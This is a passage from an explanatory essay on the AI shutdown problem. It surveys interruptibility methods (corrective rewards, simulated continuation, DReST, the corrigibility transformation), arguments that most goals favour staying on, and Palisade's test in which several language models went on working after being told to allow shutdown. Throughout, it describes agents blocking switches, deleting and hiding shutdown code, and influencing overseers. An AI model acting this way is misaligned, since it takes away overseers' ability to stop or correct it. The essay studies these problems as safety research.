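The corrective reward has to match what the learner expects, even if the learner is wrong. If the bread robot's estimate for the last three hours has drifted up to 3.4, a corrective reward of 3 leaves it 0.4 short at every stop. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that the calculation should use the agent's own model of the world where that differs from the true one. For the bread robot, this makes the corrective reward equivalent to partial-episode bootstrapping, since both give a target of 1 plus the robot's own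 estimate for the rest of the day. Armstrong and O'Rourke also show that Q-learning needs no corrective reward when an interruption only changes the policy, and that Sarsa with the corrective reward learns as Safe Sarsa does.

A compensating reward based on the learner's own expectations gives it a reason to raise them. Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that Nate Soares and colleagues identified this problem in 2015. An agent that could alter its own beliefs would gain by expecting high future reward just before somebody switched it off. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that an agent would lose no expected reward by deleting the correction. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would make the correction more stable.

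Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a method that needs no estimate of the lost reward. If designers fix the total reward at the same number whenever a certain event happens, those occasions can't affect the agent's choices, so it acts as if the event were impossible. They prove this for events that the agent can't influence, so in the bread factory the event would have to be the delivery. If every delivery day returned 1 whatever the robot did, cleaning would average 2.5 and blocking 2, and cleaning would still average more with any other fixed number. If the designers instead fixed the reward on the days when the supervisor uses the switch, the robot could prevent those days with the trolley. Blocking would then return 3, and the robot would go back to it. Deletion fails on the hill road because the robot's choice of route likewise affects whether the operator steps in.

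All these methods produce a learner that doesn't take the possibility of being stopped into account when it chooses actions. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that such an agent has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. The bread robot would have no reason to keep its off switch working if that took any time away from cleaning.

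### Letting the work continue in a simulation

Riedl and Harrison's own remedy replaces the experience the learner would lose to the interruption, instead of compensating it with extra reward. When the operator presses the button, the software disconnects the learner from the robot's sensors and motors and connects it to a simulation of the same place and task. The operator moves the real robot by remote control while the learner keeps working and collecting reward in the simulation. In the bread factory, the learner would clean a simulated floor for three hours and end the day with its usual reward of 4.

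Returning the learner to the real world is difficult because it would lose reward while the real robot travelled back to its work. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies of the learner. One controls the real robot with a frozen policy, while the other keeps learning in the simulation. When the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the learner has ever received, the software copies the simulated learner's estimates into the real robot and ends the simulation. Switching earlier could introduce a lower value into the learner's estimates, which over time might make disabling the button worthwhile.

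They tested the method in their small grid, where a learner that nobody interrupts earns 9,967 points per run. With the simulation, an interrupted learner earned the same score and never disabled the button, although the real robot spent 263 of the 1,000 steps away from the target or on its way back. The score includes reward from the simulation, so it doesn't measure how much work the real robot did.

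Without the two-copy stage, the learner earned 9,758. It still didn't disable the button in 10,000 runs, but it now had a loss to learn from. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and changed the reward for being away from the target from −1 to 0, this reduced version disabled the button every time, but the full version did not.

A simulation has to be about as rewarding as the real task. If the simulated floor were 10% easier to clean, a stop after the first hour would earn the bread robot 3.3 instead of 3, giving the robot a small reason to get itself switched off. If the simulated floor were harder to clean, the robot would have a reason to avoid the switch. A real factory is harder to simulate exactly for a camera and a robot arm than a grid is. The method also assumes that the learner has already learned how to return to the task, and that it can't inspect or change the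 circuits that reroute its sensors. Riedl and Harrison don't prove that the method works in general, and their grid had only one source of reward.

### Training for neutrality about the length of an episode

The methods described so far try to make an interrupted episode worth as much as an uninterrupted one. Thornley and colleagues instead want the learner to have no preference between episodes of different lengths, while still preferring more reward to less among episodes of the same length. They define an agent as preferring one option to another if it always chooses the first, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

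To train this behaviour, they put the learner through the same task many times in a row and reduce the reward for lengths that it has chosen often. They call the reward function *DReST*, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". In the *i*th episode of a series, collecting a coin of value c earns

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

Here n is the number of earlier episodes in the series that had the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the learner could have collected in an episode of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

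Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the learner has chosen the long one in the first two episodes. If it chooses the long one again, its reward is multiplied by 0.9. If it chooses the short one, its reward is multiplied by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A learner that always chose the long one would receive 3.6% of the normal reward in the 64th episode. It would do best to alternate, but it has no memory of earlier episodes and can't observe which one it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that, under the DReST reward, the learner's best policy is to choose each length with equal probability every time and then collect as much as it can.

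Their main test used a grid in which an episode lasts four steps, or eight if the learner presses a button that delays shutdown. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. They used REINFORCE to train ten learners with DReST and ten with ordinary reward, each for 131,072 episodes. They then measured *usefulness*, the share of the available coin value that a learner collects given the length it chose, and *neutrality*, which is 1 if it chooses the two lengths with equal probability and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The DReST learners scored 0.90 for usefulness and 0.99 for neutrality. Those trained with ordinary reward scored 0.94 and 0.20, and pressed the button almost every time.

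This definition of usefulness ignores some of the coin value a learner gives up. A learner that takes the coin worth 2 in half of its episodes and the coin worth 3 in the other half averages 2.5, while one that always presses the button gets 3. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because counting coins alone would favour learners that prefer long episodes.

Dividing by m requires knowing how much the learner could have earned, which is hard to work out for a complicated task. But a rough figure may be enough. In another grid, they left out the division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. (A learner can score 0.5, though, while choosing the same length 89% of the time.)

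Thornley and colleagues argue for training a learner to delay its shutdown half of the time, because one that never pressed the button to delay it would prefer short episodes and might misbehave on purpose to get switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead drops the requirement that an agent should not cause its own shutdown, since it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

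The argument that such a learner would allow shutdown applies to situations where it can only change the odds. Thornley and colleagues compare the learner to a person who is content to let a coin decide between two options, and so has no reason to pay somebody to bias the coin. Likewise, a learner that chooses between lengths at random should not give up reward to make one length more likely.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the rule that should result. If options X and Y could both lead to the same set of lengths l, the agent chooses X when

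$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l)$$

where u(X | l) is how good X is if the episode turns out to have length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the rule. In the bread factory, the robot runs for either one hour or four. Cleaning earns 1 in a one-hour day and 4 in a four-hour day, which makes 5. Pushing the trolley earns 0 and 3, which makes 3. A robot that followed this rule would clean, however often the supervisor stopped it, as long as the trolley sometimes failed, so that both lengths remained possible.

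Hudson objects that very unlikely lengths can dominate such a choice. Suppose the bread robot runs all night once a year, and some preparation every morning would lower its return by 0.5 on all other days but raise it by 3 on that day. The rule adds −0.5 for a one-hour day, −0.5 for a four-hour day and +3 for the long night to get +2, so the robot prepares every morning. Designers could give less weight to rare lengths, but they would have to know in advance which ones are rare.

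The argument also assumes that an agent must always give something up to resist shutdown. If a robot could block a switch without giving anything up, the argument wouldn't imply that it would leave the switch alone. Thornley and colleagues call their argument plausible but "somewhat speculative", and their grid experiment doesn't test it, because the button in the grid always had the same effect.

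Cullen and colleagues tested whether the training carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks with PPO and A2C on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which matched a training grid, even when rotated or reflected. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of a similar choice. Each description offered five options, such as pressing the button and collecting the more valuable coin. The 1,000 test descriptions used higher coin values than the training ones.

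| Learner | Reward | Usefulness in testing | Neutrality in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST networks were more useful in new grids than networks trained with ordinary reward. On the training grids, PPO networks had scored higher with ordinary reward (0.947) than with DReST (0.886). The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

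Another test addressed shutdown more directly, with 100 prompts in which the language model could influence a human overseer who was going to shut it down. In the published example, a model that leaves the overseer alone has a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46, an average of 23.5. Influencing the overseer changes this to a 25% chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of a late one with 30, an average of 24.5. Influence therefore raises the average but lowers the number of coins for both early and late shutdown. The model trained with ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%.

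The difference is large, but the rule above implies that the model should never choose to influence the overseer, and 47% is close to chance. Training had taught the model to pick at random between two options, and it may simply have done the same here. Cullen and colleagues leave a fuller test of the rule to later work.

### Scoring actions as if the learner could refuse

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* first adds to each action a decision to accept or refuse any shutdown or change of goal that people request during that step. Because refusing carries no penalty, the learner has no reason to spend time blocking the switch. It would refuse every request, though, so the next step is to change the reward.

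For every action, the learner estimates the return it would get under its original goal if it took that action and refused. It receives this estimate as its reward, whether it actually refuses or not, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb 1(i = 1)$$

Here a₀ is the action combined with refusal, a₁ is the same action combined with acceptance, and Q_G is the value under the original goal. The last term equals δ if the learner accepts and 0 if it refuses. The new discount is 0, so the learner looks only at this immediate reward. The future still counts, but only through the estimate. At p = 1/2, the bread robot's four options compare as follows:

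| Option | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and refuse | 4 | 4 |
| Clean and accept | 2.5 | 4 + δ |
| Block the switch and refuse | 3 | 3 |
| Block the switch and accept | 3 | 3 + δ |

The robot cleans and accepts the shutdown. Unlike a compensatory reward, which has to be the right size, the bonus can be any size above 0 because it is the same for every action.

Hudson proves that the new goal gives the learner no incentive to avoid updates and leads to the same actions as the original goal until somebody requests an update. The proof holds only if the original goal doesn't reward staying unchanged and the world responds the same way whichever goal the learner has. The second condition might fail if people treated a robot that accepts shutdown differently (Hudson expects they would cooperate with it more). Blocking a request must also lose the learner some reward, because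 the transformation doesn't discourage blocking that loses none. Designers therefore have to ensure that disrupting the off switch reduces the learner's reward.

The method also depends on knowing what would happen after a refusal. On days without a request, accepting and refusing lead to the same result, so the learner can use those days for its estimate. If requests are very frequent, it also needs to see what happens when some refusals take effect. Hudson suggests letting refusals take effect with a small probability, much as Orseau and Armstrong's button has to fail sometimes. The bonus makes accepting better than refusing even if the estimate is wrong, because the same estimate applies to both. A bad estimate could still make the robot prefer the trolley to cleaning.

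Hudson also proposes a way to keep an agent from gaining reward by inflating its own expectations. The agent receives its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so an action that changes its beliefs or its goal takes effect too late to raise that reward.

In Hudson's first experiment, a learner had to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the learner down and a button that disabled the tile. One tile represented a proper shutdown request, which the learner could refuse, and the other an improper one. The intended behaviour was to disable only the improper tile and accept a shutdown at the proper one. Hudson trained five versions of the learner 64 times each. The results below are for the layout in which both tiles were active at the start.

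| Version | Accepted the proper shutdown | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

The tile triggered a shutdown request only 90% of the time, so the transformed learner accepted nearly every request. The version that couldn't refuse, which is the most like the bread robot, mostly learned to disable the tile.

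The version with an extra reward of 128 should have sought out shutdown, because shutdown was worth four times as much as the goal. It rarely did, which reflects the training more than the incentive. All the versions had first trained on 512 episodes in which they refused every request, and then on only 1,024 more. The comparison therefore shows that the transformation is easier to learn from that starting point, but not that a large extra reward could never work.

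The second experiment tested a change of goal. A learner earned a reward of 1 for every fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it had a 90% chance of triggering a request to switch to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Hudson wanted the learner to pick fruit whether or not it was supervised, and then accept the change. The table shows how often each version accepted the change, averaged over 32 training runs.

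| Version | Fruit on 60% of tiles | 40% of tiles | 20% of tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extra reward of 64 for accepting | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| Unable to refuse | 30% | 48% | 65% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 98% | 98% | 95% |

With fruit on 60% of tiles, the version that couldn't refuse picked an average of 0.3 supervised fruits per episode, compared with 7.8 for ordinary reward. It also picked fewer ripe fruits, 5.4 instead of 8.1. The learner had changed its work to avoid being corrected, as the warehouse robot did when it stayed indoors. Where fruit was plentiful, the large extra reward did almost as well as the transformation. Where fruit was scarce, the learner found that reward less often, and it often ignored a ripe fruit beside it to look for a supervised one. Hudson describes these results as preliminary and has no guarantee that a learner will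 converge on the intended behaviour.

### What each method must know in advance

Each of these methods requires some information from designers, but not a list of every way a learner might interfere with its switch.

| Method | What designers must know or provide |
|---|---|
| Deleting interrupted episodes | that the interruptions are unrelated to how the episode was going |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | which endings belong to the task, and a good estimate for the state at the cut |
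| Fixed compensatory reward | the exact reward still to come at every possible moment of interruption |
| Corrective reward | the learner's own estimate of that reward, protected from tampering |
| Simulated continuation | a simulation that is as rewarding as the real task, and a learner that can find its way back |
| DReST | the length of each episode, a rough figure for the most it could have earned, and a task that can be repeated without the learner noticing |
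| Corrigibility transformation | which requests are proper, a working option to refuse them, and a good estimate of what would follow a refusal |

Bootstrapping, corrective rewards and the corrigibility transformation all need an estimate of the reward the learner would have received if nobody had interrupted it. That estimate comes mainly from uninterrupted experience, which is scarcest in the situations where people most often have to step in. DReST avoids this problem, but it relies on the untested assumption that a learner trained to choose between trajectory lengths at random will also leave its off switch alone.

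## Agents that foresee an interruption they have never experienced

Safe Sarsa, deletion and partial-episode bootstrapping all change what an agent learns from an interruption after it has happened. That is enough for an agent that learns about its off switch only from past interruptions. But before a planner is ever interrupted, it can use its model of the world to predict that an interruption would reduce its reward.

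Suppose the bread factory buys a planner. It learns from the floor plan and the staff handbook that deliveries come without notice on half of all days, and that the supervisor switches the robot off for each one. On its first morning, it calculates that cleaning will return 2.5 on average and that blocking the switch will return 3, so it fetches the trolley to block the switch. The learner in the six-day example did this only after two stops and a lucky morning of exploration. The designers can't edit the planner's record of interruptions, because it doesn't have any yet.

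### Why most goals favour staying on

A planner can resist shutdown without wishing to survive. Arbital's article *Utility indifference* gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips and resists shutdown because it expects to make fewer of them if it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that the agent has to be running to achieve. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's version of the argument, in which a machine will act to preserve its existence "given more or less *any* definite objective".

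The learner's inequality, pqL > c, also applies to a planner, but the planner has to forecast p, q and L. L is how much a stop would set back the agent's goal, and it can be 0. If a robot's goal is a clean floor by evening, L is 0 when a human cleaner will finish the job. L is also 0 for a coffee robot that has already delivered the coffee. For a goal without an end point, such as making as many paperclips as possible, L is always above 0.

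Conitzer dwells on the words "more or less" because an AI whose goal is to be shut down would be an exception. The proposal resembles the shutdown-seeking systems described earlier. The AI runs inside a weak software enclosure, with its off switch just outside and a much stronger enclosure around both, so an AI that became able to break out would reach the switch first. But even an AI with this goal can have reason to stay on for a while. Conitzer notes that an AI that can't yet reach its switch might gather power to get there. It might also delay its shutdown to make sure the plan works, or launch other AI systems to ensure that it stays off.

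An objective can also lead an agent to preserve itself when death doesn't end its chance to earn reward. Conitzer cites an experiment with game-playing agents driven by curiosity. Death only sent them back to the beginning of the game, but they avoided it because the beginning had become too familiar. Those agents learned to avoid death by playing, but a planner with the same objective could presumably work out in advance that it should.

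### Yudkowsky's objection

The bread planner illustrates Yudkowsky's objection to interruptibility as a general solution. If an AI foresees a shutdown before anyone has ever shut it off, changing how it treats past interruptions comes too late. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it.

To explain this second point, Arbital supposes that programmers add a function that suspends the paperclip agent when somebody presses a button. The rest of the program still searches for ways to make paperclips. If the agent can edit its own code and correctly predicts that the function will reduce its output, deleting the function is one way to make more paperclips, and the agent might try to hide the deletion. Everitt and colleagues' "realistic" agent protects its utility function for much the same reason. Orseau and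 Armstrong's proofs don't address this danger because their learners can't modify themselves.

The objection is strong against remedies that edit the record, but weaker against compensatory rewards. If the bread planner's predictions include a compensatory reward of 3 whenever the supervisor switches it off after an hour, its expected return from cleaning is 4 on any day, so it leaves the switch alone from the first morning. Foresight helps here because the planner predicts the compensation as well as the interruption.

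But foresight also exposes flaws in such payments. Arbital discusses an early proposal by Stuart Armstrong for an agent with a normal goal and a shutdown goal that takes over when somebody presses the button. Like the corrective reward described earlier, the payment at that moment is the most the agent could have expected under the normal goal minus the most it can expect under the shutdown goal. Suppose the bread robot could still earn 3 by cleaning, and the shutdown goal gives it 2 for parking safely. The payment is 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot's total is 2 + 1 = 3. Now suppose the robot has filled its parking space with crates, so it can earn nothing under the shutdown goal. The payment rises to 3, and the total is still 3. The robot loses nothing by ruining its shutdown, so it has no reason to keep the parking space clear or to preserve its shutdown function.

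Another approach is to have the agent plan as if the button had a fixed chance of being pressed, say 25%, whatever the agent does. It then gains nothing by changing the real odds of a press. But Arbital points out that the agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. In every future where nobody presses the button, the ticket has won. The agent gives those futures a weight of 75%, so it acts as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. The rule that Cullen and colleagues derive for DReST agents also leaves out the probabilities of different episode lengths, so a capable planner that followed it might find a similar trick.

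### The universal agent as a reply

Orseau and Armstrong proved that an idealised universal agent is safely interruptible. Although this agent has powerful foresight, they conclude that it "will not try to prevent a human operator" from repeatedly forcing it to follow a worse policy. If they are right, foresight alone is not enough to make an agent resist interruption.

The result depends on where the interruption appears in the agent's model. Each environment the agent considers takes the history and the next action and returns an observation, so it predicts what will follow an action but not which action the agent will take. The agent fills in its future actions by assuming it will follow the best policy it has found. Because the interruption replaces the chosen action inside the agent's own software, an agent that has been stopped a thousand times learns a great deal about what follows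 a stop but doesn't come to expect another one.

Arbital describes this as "a particular kind of blindness", and argues that it would probably be unusual in an artificial general intelligence. (The article attributes the result to a modified version of AIXI, although the proof concerns Lattimore and Hutter's agent. Both plan on the assumption that they will take the best action later, so the criticism applies to either.)

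Suppose the same agent has a different switch. Deliveries come every second day, and the supervisor cuts the robot's power at the wall. The agent then receives blank observations and no reward until the next morning, whatever action it chooses. This is a fact about the environment, so the agent can learn it. It will learn to clean on free days, for a return of 4, and to block the switch on delivery days, for a return of 3 instead of 1. If an environment with such power cuts came first on its list of hypotheses, it would block the switch on its first delivery day, before anyone had stopped it.

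Orseau and Armstrong's result shows that an agent can know a great deal about the world without resisting interruption, but the result depends on keeping the interruption out of the agent's forecasts. That is plausible for a robot whose software hands control to an operator, but much less so for a system that knows it runs on a computer and can read about the people who might turn that computer off. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to such a system.

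### A shutdown that nobody can learn from

An agent cannot learn from a permanent shutdown. Martin and colleagues model this case by making death part of the environment. For each action, the environment assigns probabilities to the possible next observations. If these add up to 0.9, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent dies and receives no observation. An agent that knows these probabilities avoids certain death when rewards are positive, as described earlier, but an agent that has to learn them behaves differently.

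Suppose a planner initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that its environment is safe and that there is a 10% chance each day that somebody will switch it off for good. After it survives ten days, the probability of the risky hypothesis has fallen from 50% to 26%, and after thirty days to 4%. This happens even if the risky hypothesis is true, because only a shutdown would be evidence for it, and the planner doesn't survive a shutdown to learn from it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying shrinks to zero in this way along the course of action it actually follows.

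If the agent never takes the risk, it doesn't become more confident. In one example from Martin and colleagues, an agent can either stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets evidence about whether the fall would kill it. The same applies to a planner that blocks its switch every morning from the start. Both hypotheses predict that it will survive while the switch is blocked, so its estimate stays at 50% and it keeps blocking. What it believed on the first day could therefore determine its behaviour permanently. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently from these idealised ones.

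### Counting the goals that training leaves open

So far the planner's goal has been the reward its designers chose. Training might instead produce some other goal that led to the same behaviour during training. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists several attempts to prove that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power, including the ability to keep running. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies this approach to goals consistent with an agent's training.

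A goal here is a list of numbers, one reward for each state. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every list under which the agent's actions in its training states are best. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

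Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where one action is certain to shut it down. For example, the bread robot might be in an unfamiliar building, where it can switch itself off or go to one of three rooms and stay there. The "off" state gives its reward once, while a room gives its reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 10.

Suppose the robot's goal assigns 50 to being off and 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms, and each room is worth ten times its number. Being off is worth 50 and the best room is worth 30, so the robot switches itself off. Swapping the 50 with any room's number makes that room worth 500, so the robot stays on. Each goal that favours shutdown can be turned into three goals that favour staying on in this way, and all of them fit the training equally well because training never involved these rooms.

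In general, let V be the discounted number of times that the agent can expect to visit a room. If shutdown is the best choice, then

$$r_{\text{off}} \ge V\,r_{\text{room}} > r_{\text{room}}$$

where the last step needs V to be greater than 1. After the swap, the room is worth V times the larger number and being off is worth only the smaller one, so the agent stays on. With n such rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown. This is 75% for three rooms and 99% for ninety-nine.

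The result rests on six assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list as questions for later work. The two most important are that training selects a goal at random from the compatible set and that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it met in training. Given these, training has no influence on how the robot values the new building, so any value is as likely to belong to a room as to the "off" state. This would no longer hold if the robot carried over a liking for clean floors. It would also fail if the robot had already met its "off" state in training, because swapping that state's value with a room's could then change what the robot should have done during training.

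The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters a great deal. If the four rewards are −50, −1, −2 and −3, the robot receives a room's reward at every step but the reward for being off only once. It then stays on only if the −50 is assigned to being off, so three quarters of the possible arrangements favour shutdown. Martin and colleagues found the same reversal when they shifted all rewards below zero.

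The discount has to be high enough for return visits to matter. Suppose the robot needs three steps to reach a room and can come back to it every five steps after that. At a discount of 0.9, V is about 2, so the room counts towards n. At 0.7, V is only about 0.6, so the room doesn't count. The requirement of finitely many states and actions is less important, since it mainly makes the counting possible. The remaining assumption, that the agent learns a goal at all, is the most disputed.

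### Does reward become the goal?

Krakovna and Kramar assume that a trained agent ends up pursuing something that can be written as a reward function, though they don't claim that this is the training reward itself. Some alignment researchers reject this assumption as a description of trained neural networks. They argue that reward is a signal the training software uses to change a policy, and that the policy need not come to aim for it.

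This argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods. When the bread robot receives reward for cleaning, the update strengthens whatever computations led to the action. These might amount to "if there are crumbs ahead, drive over them". The robot can follow that rule without representing reward or calculating how much it will receive by evening. Even if the robot later discovered that a button in the office controls its reward, it might have no reason to press the button, because training had strengthened computations about crumbs, not reward.

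Training selects policies that earn a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward during training, such as the removal of crumbs. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't treat that as their main aim. A clear test would be to let the robot choose between reward without a clean floor and a clean floor without reward. It would count as a reward optimiser only if it reliably took the reward.

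Critics also doubt that training picks at random among the goals compatible with it. Researchers trained a neural network to steer a simulated mouse through mazes in which the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still tended to head for that corner, and to look for cheese once it got there. Someone guessing from what training had reinforced would have predicted roughly this behavior. A randomly picked compatible goal would be very unlikely to produce it, because that goal could just as well reward reaching the bottom-left square.

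Defenders of the counting argument accept that its assumption about goals is strong, but reply that the argument is meant to predict only whether an agent will avoid shutdown. An attraction to cheese or to a corner could count as a goal in a loose sense, and staying on would help with either. Defenders also point out that a policy can act as if it were maximising a reward function without storing that function. These are fair points about the word "goal", but they don't justify assuming that the goal is drawn at random, and the figure of n/(n + 1) depends on that assumption.

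The two sides would make different forecasts for a robot that nobody has ever interrupted:

| Account | What the robot does when it first meets its off switch |
|---|---|
| Learning only from past stops | leaves the switch alone, because it has never lost reward through it |
| Krakovna and Kramar | avoids shutdown under most of the goals that fit its training, if the situation is new enough |
| Reward shapes the policy without becoming its goal | depends on what training strengthened: a set of cleaning habits would ignore the switch, while a planner that aims for clean floors might protect its ability to clean |

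Riedl and Harrison's uninterrupted learner left the button alone, as predicted in the first row, but it had no model of the world and was not in a new situation. The critics argue that one has to find out what training has produced, and that counting reward functions is a poor way to do so. They don't deny that a planner with goals might resist shutdown.

Even if a robot did resist being shut down, its reasons would matter. Suppose the factory wants to replace it with a faster model. A robot that aims for clean floors should accept this if it believes the new one will do the job better, whereas a robot that aims for its own future reward should resist. Seeing a robot block its switch would not be enough to tell which aim it has.

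### An experiment with earplugs

One proposed experiment would test whether an agent can work out how to avoid an interruption without ever having earned reward by doing so. The agent moves around a grid, and an alert sound is its signal to stand still. It can sometimes put in earplugs, which block the sound for the rest of the episode.

In the first phase, every reward is 0, so the agent only learns to predict its environment, including that it never hears the alert after putting in the earplugs. In the second phase, it earns reward for reaching marked squares. The alert goes off at random times, and the agent then loses 1 for every step on which it doesn't stand still. It has no earplugs in this phase. In the final phase, it has both earplugs and a square to reach for the first time. The proposal is to use MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it. If the agent combines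 what it learned in the two earlier phases, it should put in the earplugs on its first step and then walk to the square.

Putting in the earplugs takes one step, so they are worth using only if the agent expects to lose more time to the alert. Suppose the discount is 0.9, and there is a probability p that an alert will hold the agent still for D steps on its way. The earplugs then pay if

$$p\,(1 - 0.9^{D}) > 0.1$$

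If the alert lasts five steps, p has to be above 24% for the earplugs to be worth using. If it lasts ten, 15% is enough. If it lasts only one, they are never worth using. The experimenters could check whether the agent's behaviour changes near these thresholds. They could also remove the marked square. The agent would then have nowhere to go and would gain nothing from the earplugs, so it should use them less often.

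The proposal dates from the winter of 2022–23, and its author wanted other people to carry it out. Nobody seems to have published results from it. A positive result would be good evidence that an agent can learn to avoid interruption without trial and error. But the agent would have heard many alerts while earning reward, so it would not be foreseeing an interruption it had never experienced. A stricter version would let the agent see the effects of an external off switch only in the phase without rewards, and then train it on its task with nobody using the switch.

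A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have failed to connect the earplugs with its new task, or it might never have learned to give weight to a delay of a few steps. To look for the cause, the experimenters could check whether MuZero predicts a higher return after putting in the earplugs than after walking straight towards the square.

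## Do language models trained with reinforcement learning learn to avoid shutdown?

Several language models have kept working after someone told them to stop. Developers first train these models to predict human text and then, increasingly, use reinforcement learning, so the models might have learned to avoid shutdown as the bread robot did, by losing reward when they were shut down. They might instead be imitating the people and fictional machines they have read about, or treating an instruction to finish a task as more important than an instruction to stop. Or they might reason, like the planner, that they can't finish the task once they are off.

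### What happens during training

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the published methods. The model's action is to write the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and its state is the prompt plus the text written so far. An episode ends when the model marks its answer as complete or reaches a length limit. The model usually receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. Nearly all training software leaves out the discount. An agent that uses tools alternates between writing and reading the tools' results, but it may also receive just one reward at the end of the interaction, as in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

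Most of these are policy-gradient methods that learn from the reward an attempt received, without bootstrapping. A common version compares several attempts at the same task and makes the tokens in the better ones more likely.

If somebody interrupted a model during such training, it could easily learn to avoid interruption. Suppose a coding agent always earns 1 when it can finish, but the software stops half of its attempts early with a reward of 0, so the average is 0.5. An attempt in which the agent happens to prevent the stop always earns 1, so the update strengthens every token in it, including those that prevented the stop. In the inequality pqL > c, L is the reward the agent can still expect. Unlike the bread robot's, it doesn't shrink as the work goes on, because the agent receives nothing until the end. The reward lost by avoiding interruption, c, may be close to 0, since a few extra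 tokens usually don't reduce the reward. The agent also wouldn't need a long run of lucky moves to find a way to prevent the stop, because human text contains plenty of information about off switches.

The published methods are missing p, the frequency of stops, because nobody presses a switch and so the model has no shutdowns to learn from. The closest equivalent is a limit on the length of answers. Yang and colleagues describe a method that gives no reward to any answer above a limit, and lowers the limit during training. The model can't change the limit, so it learns to write shorter answers, much as the bread robot learned to clean slowly when that prevented stops. *ESPO* (2026) describes a method that cuts off attempts that seem to be failing. These attempts would probably have earned little reward, so the model loses little when they are stopped.

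An experiment with simulated robots shows what could happen if developers did add interruptions. Pronovost and colleagues ended the episode at each emergency stop but gave no penalty for stops. The robot still learned to avoid them, and its success at the task collapsed. They solved the problem with a form of partial-episode bootstrapping, which relies on an estimate of the reward still to come. Most methods for training language models don't make that estimate, so developers would need a different remedy, such as discarding the interrupted attempts.

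All this concerns published methods, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't publish full details of how they train their models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an expired session, a crashed tool or a supervisor's command ever ends an episode without reward in these companies' training.

### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the best-known test of shutdown resistance, which Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

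An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time. When told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, it resisted 2% of the time.

Schlatter and colleagues attribute the resistance to incomplete tasks. But Landymore reports in *Go Out Swinging* that Palisade also said it had no robust explanation for why models sometimes resist. Thorstad points out that the models had an assigned task and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4.

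### Were the instructions ambiguous?

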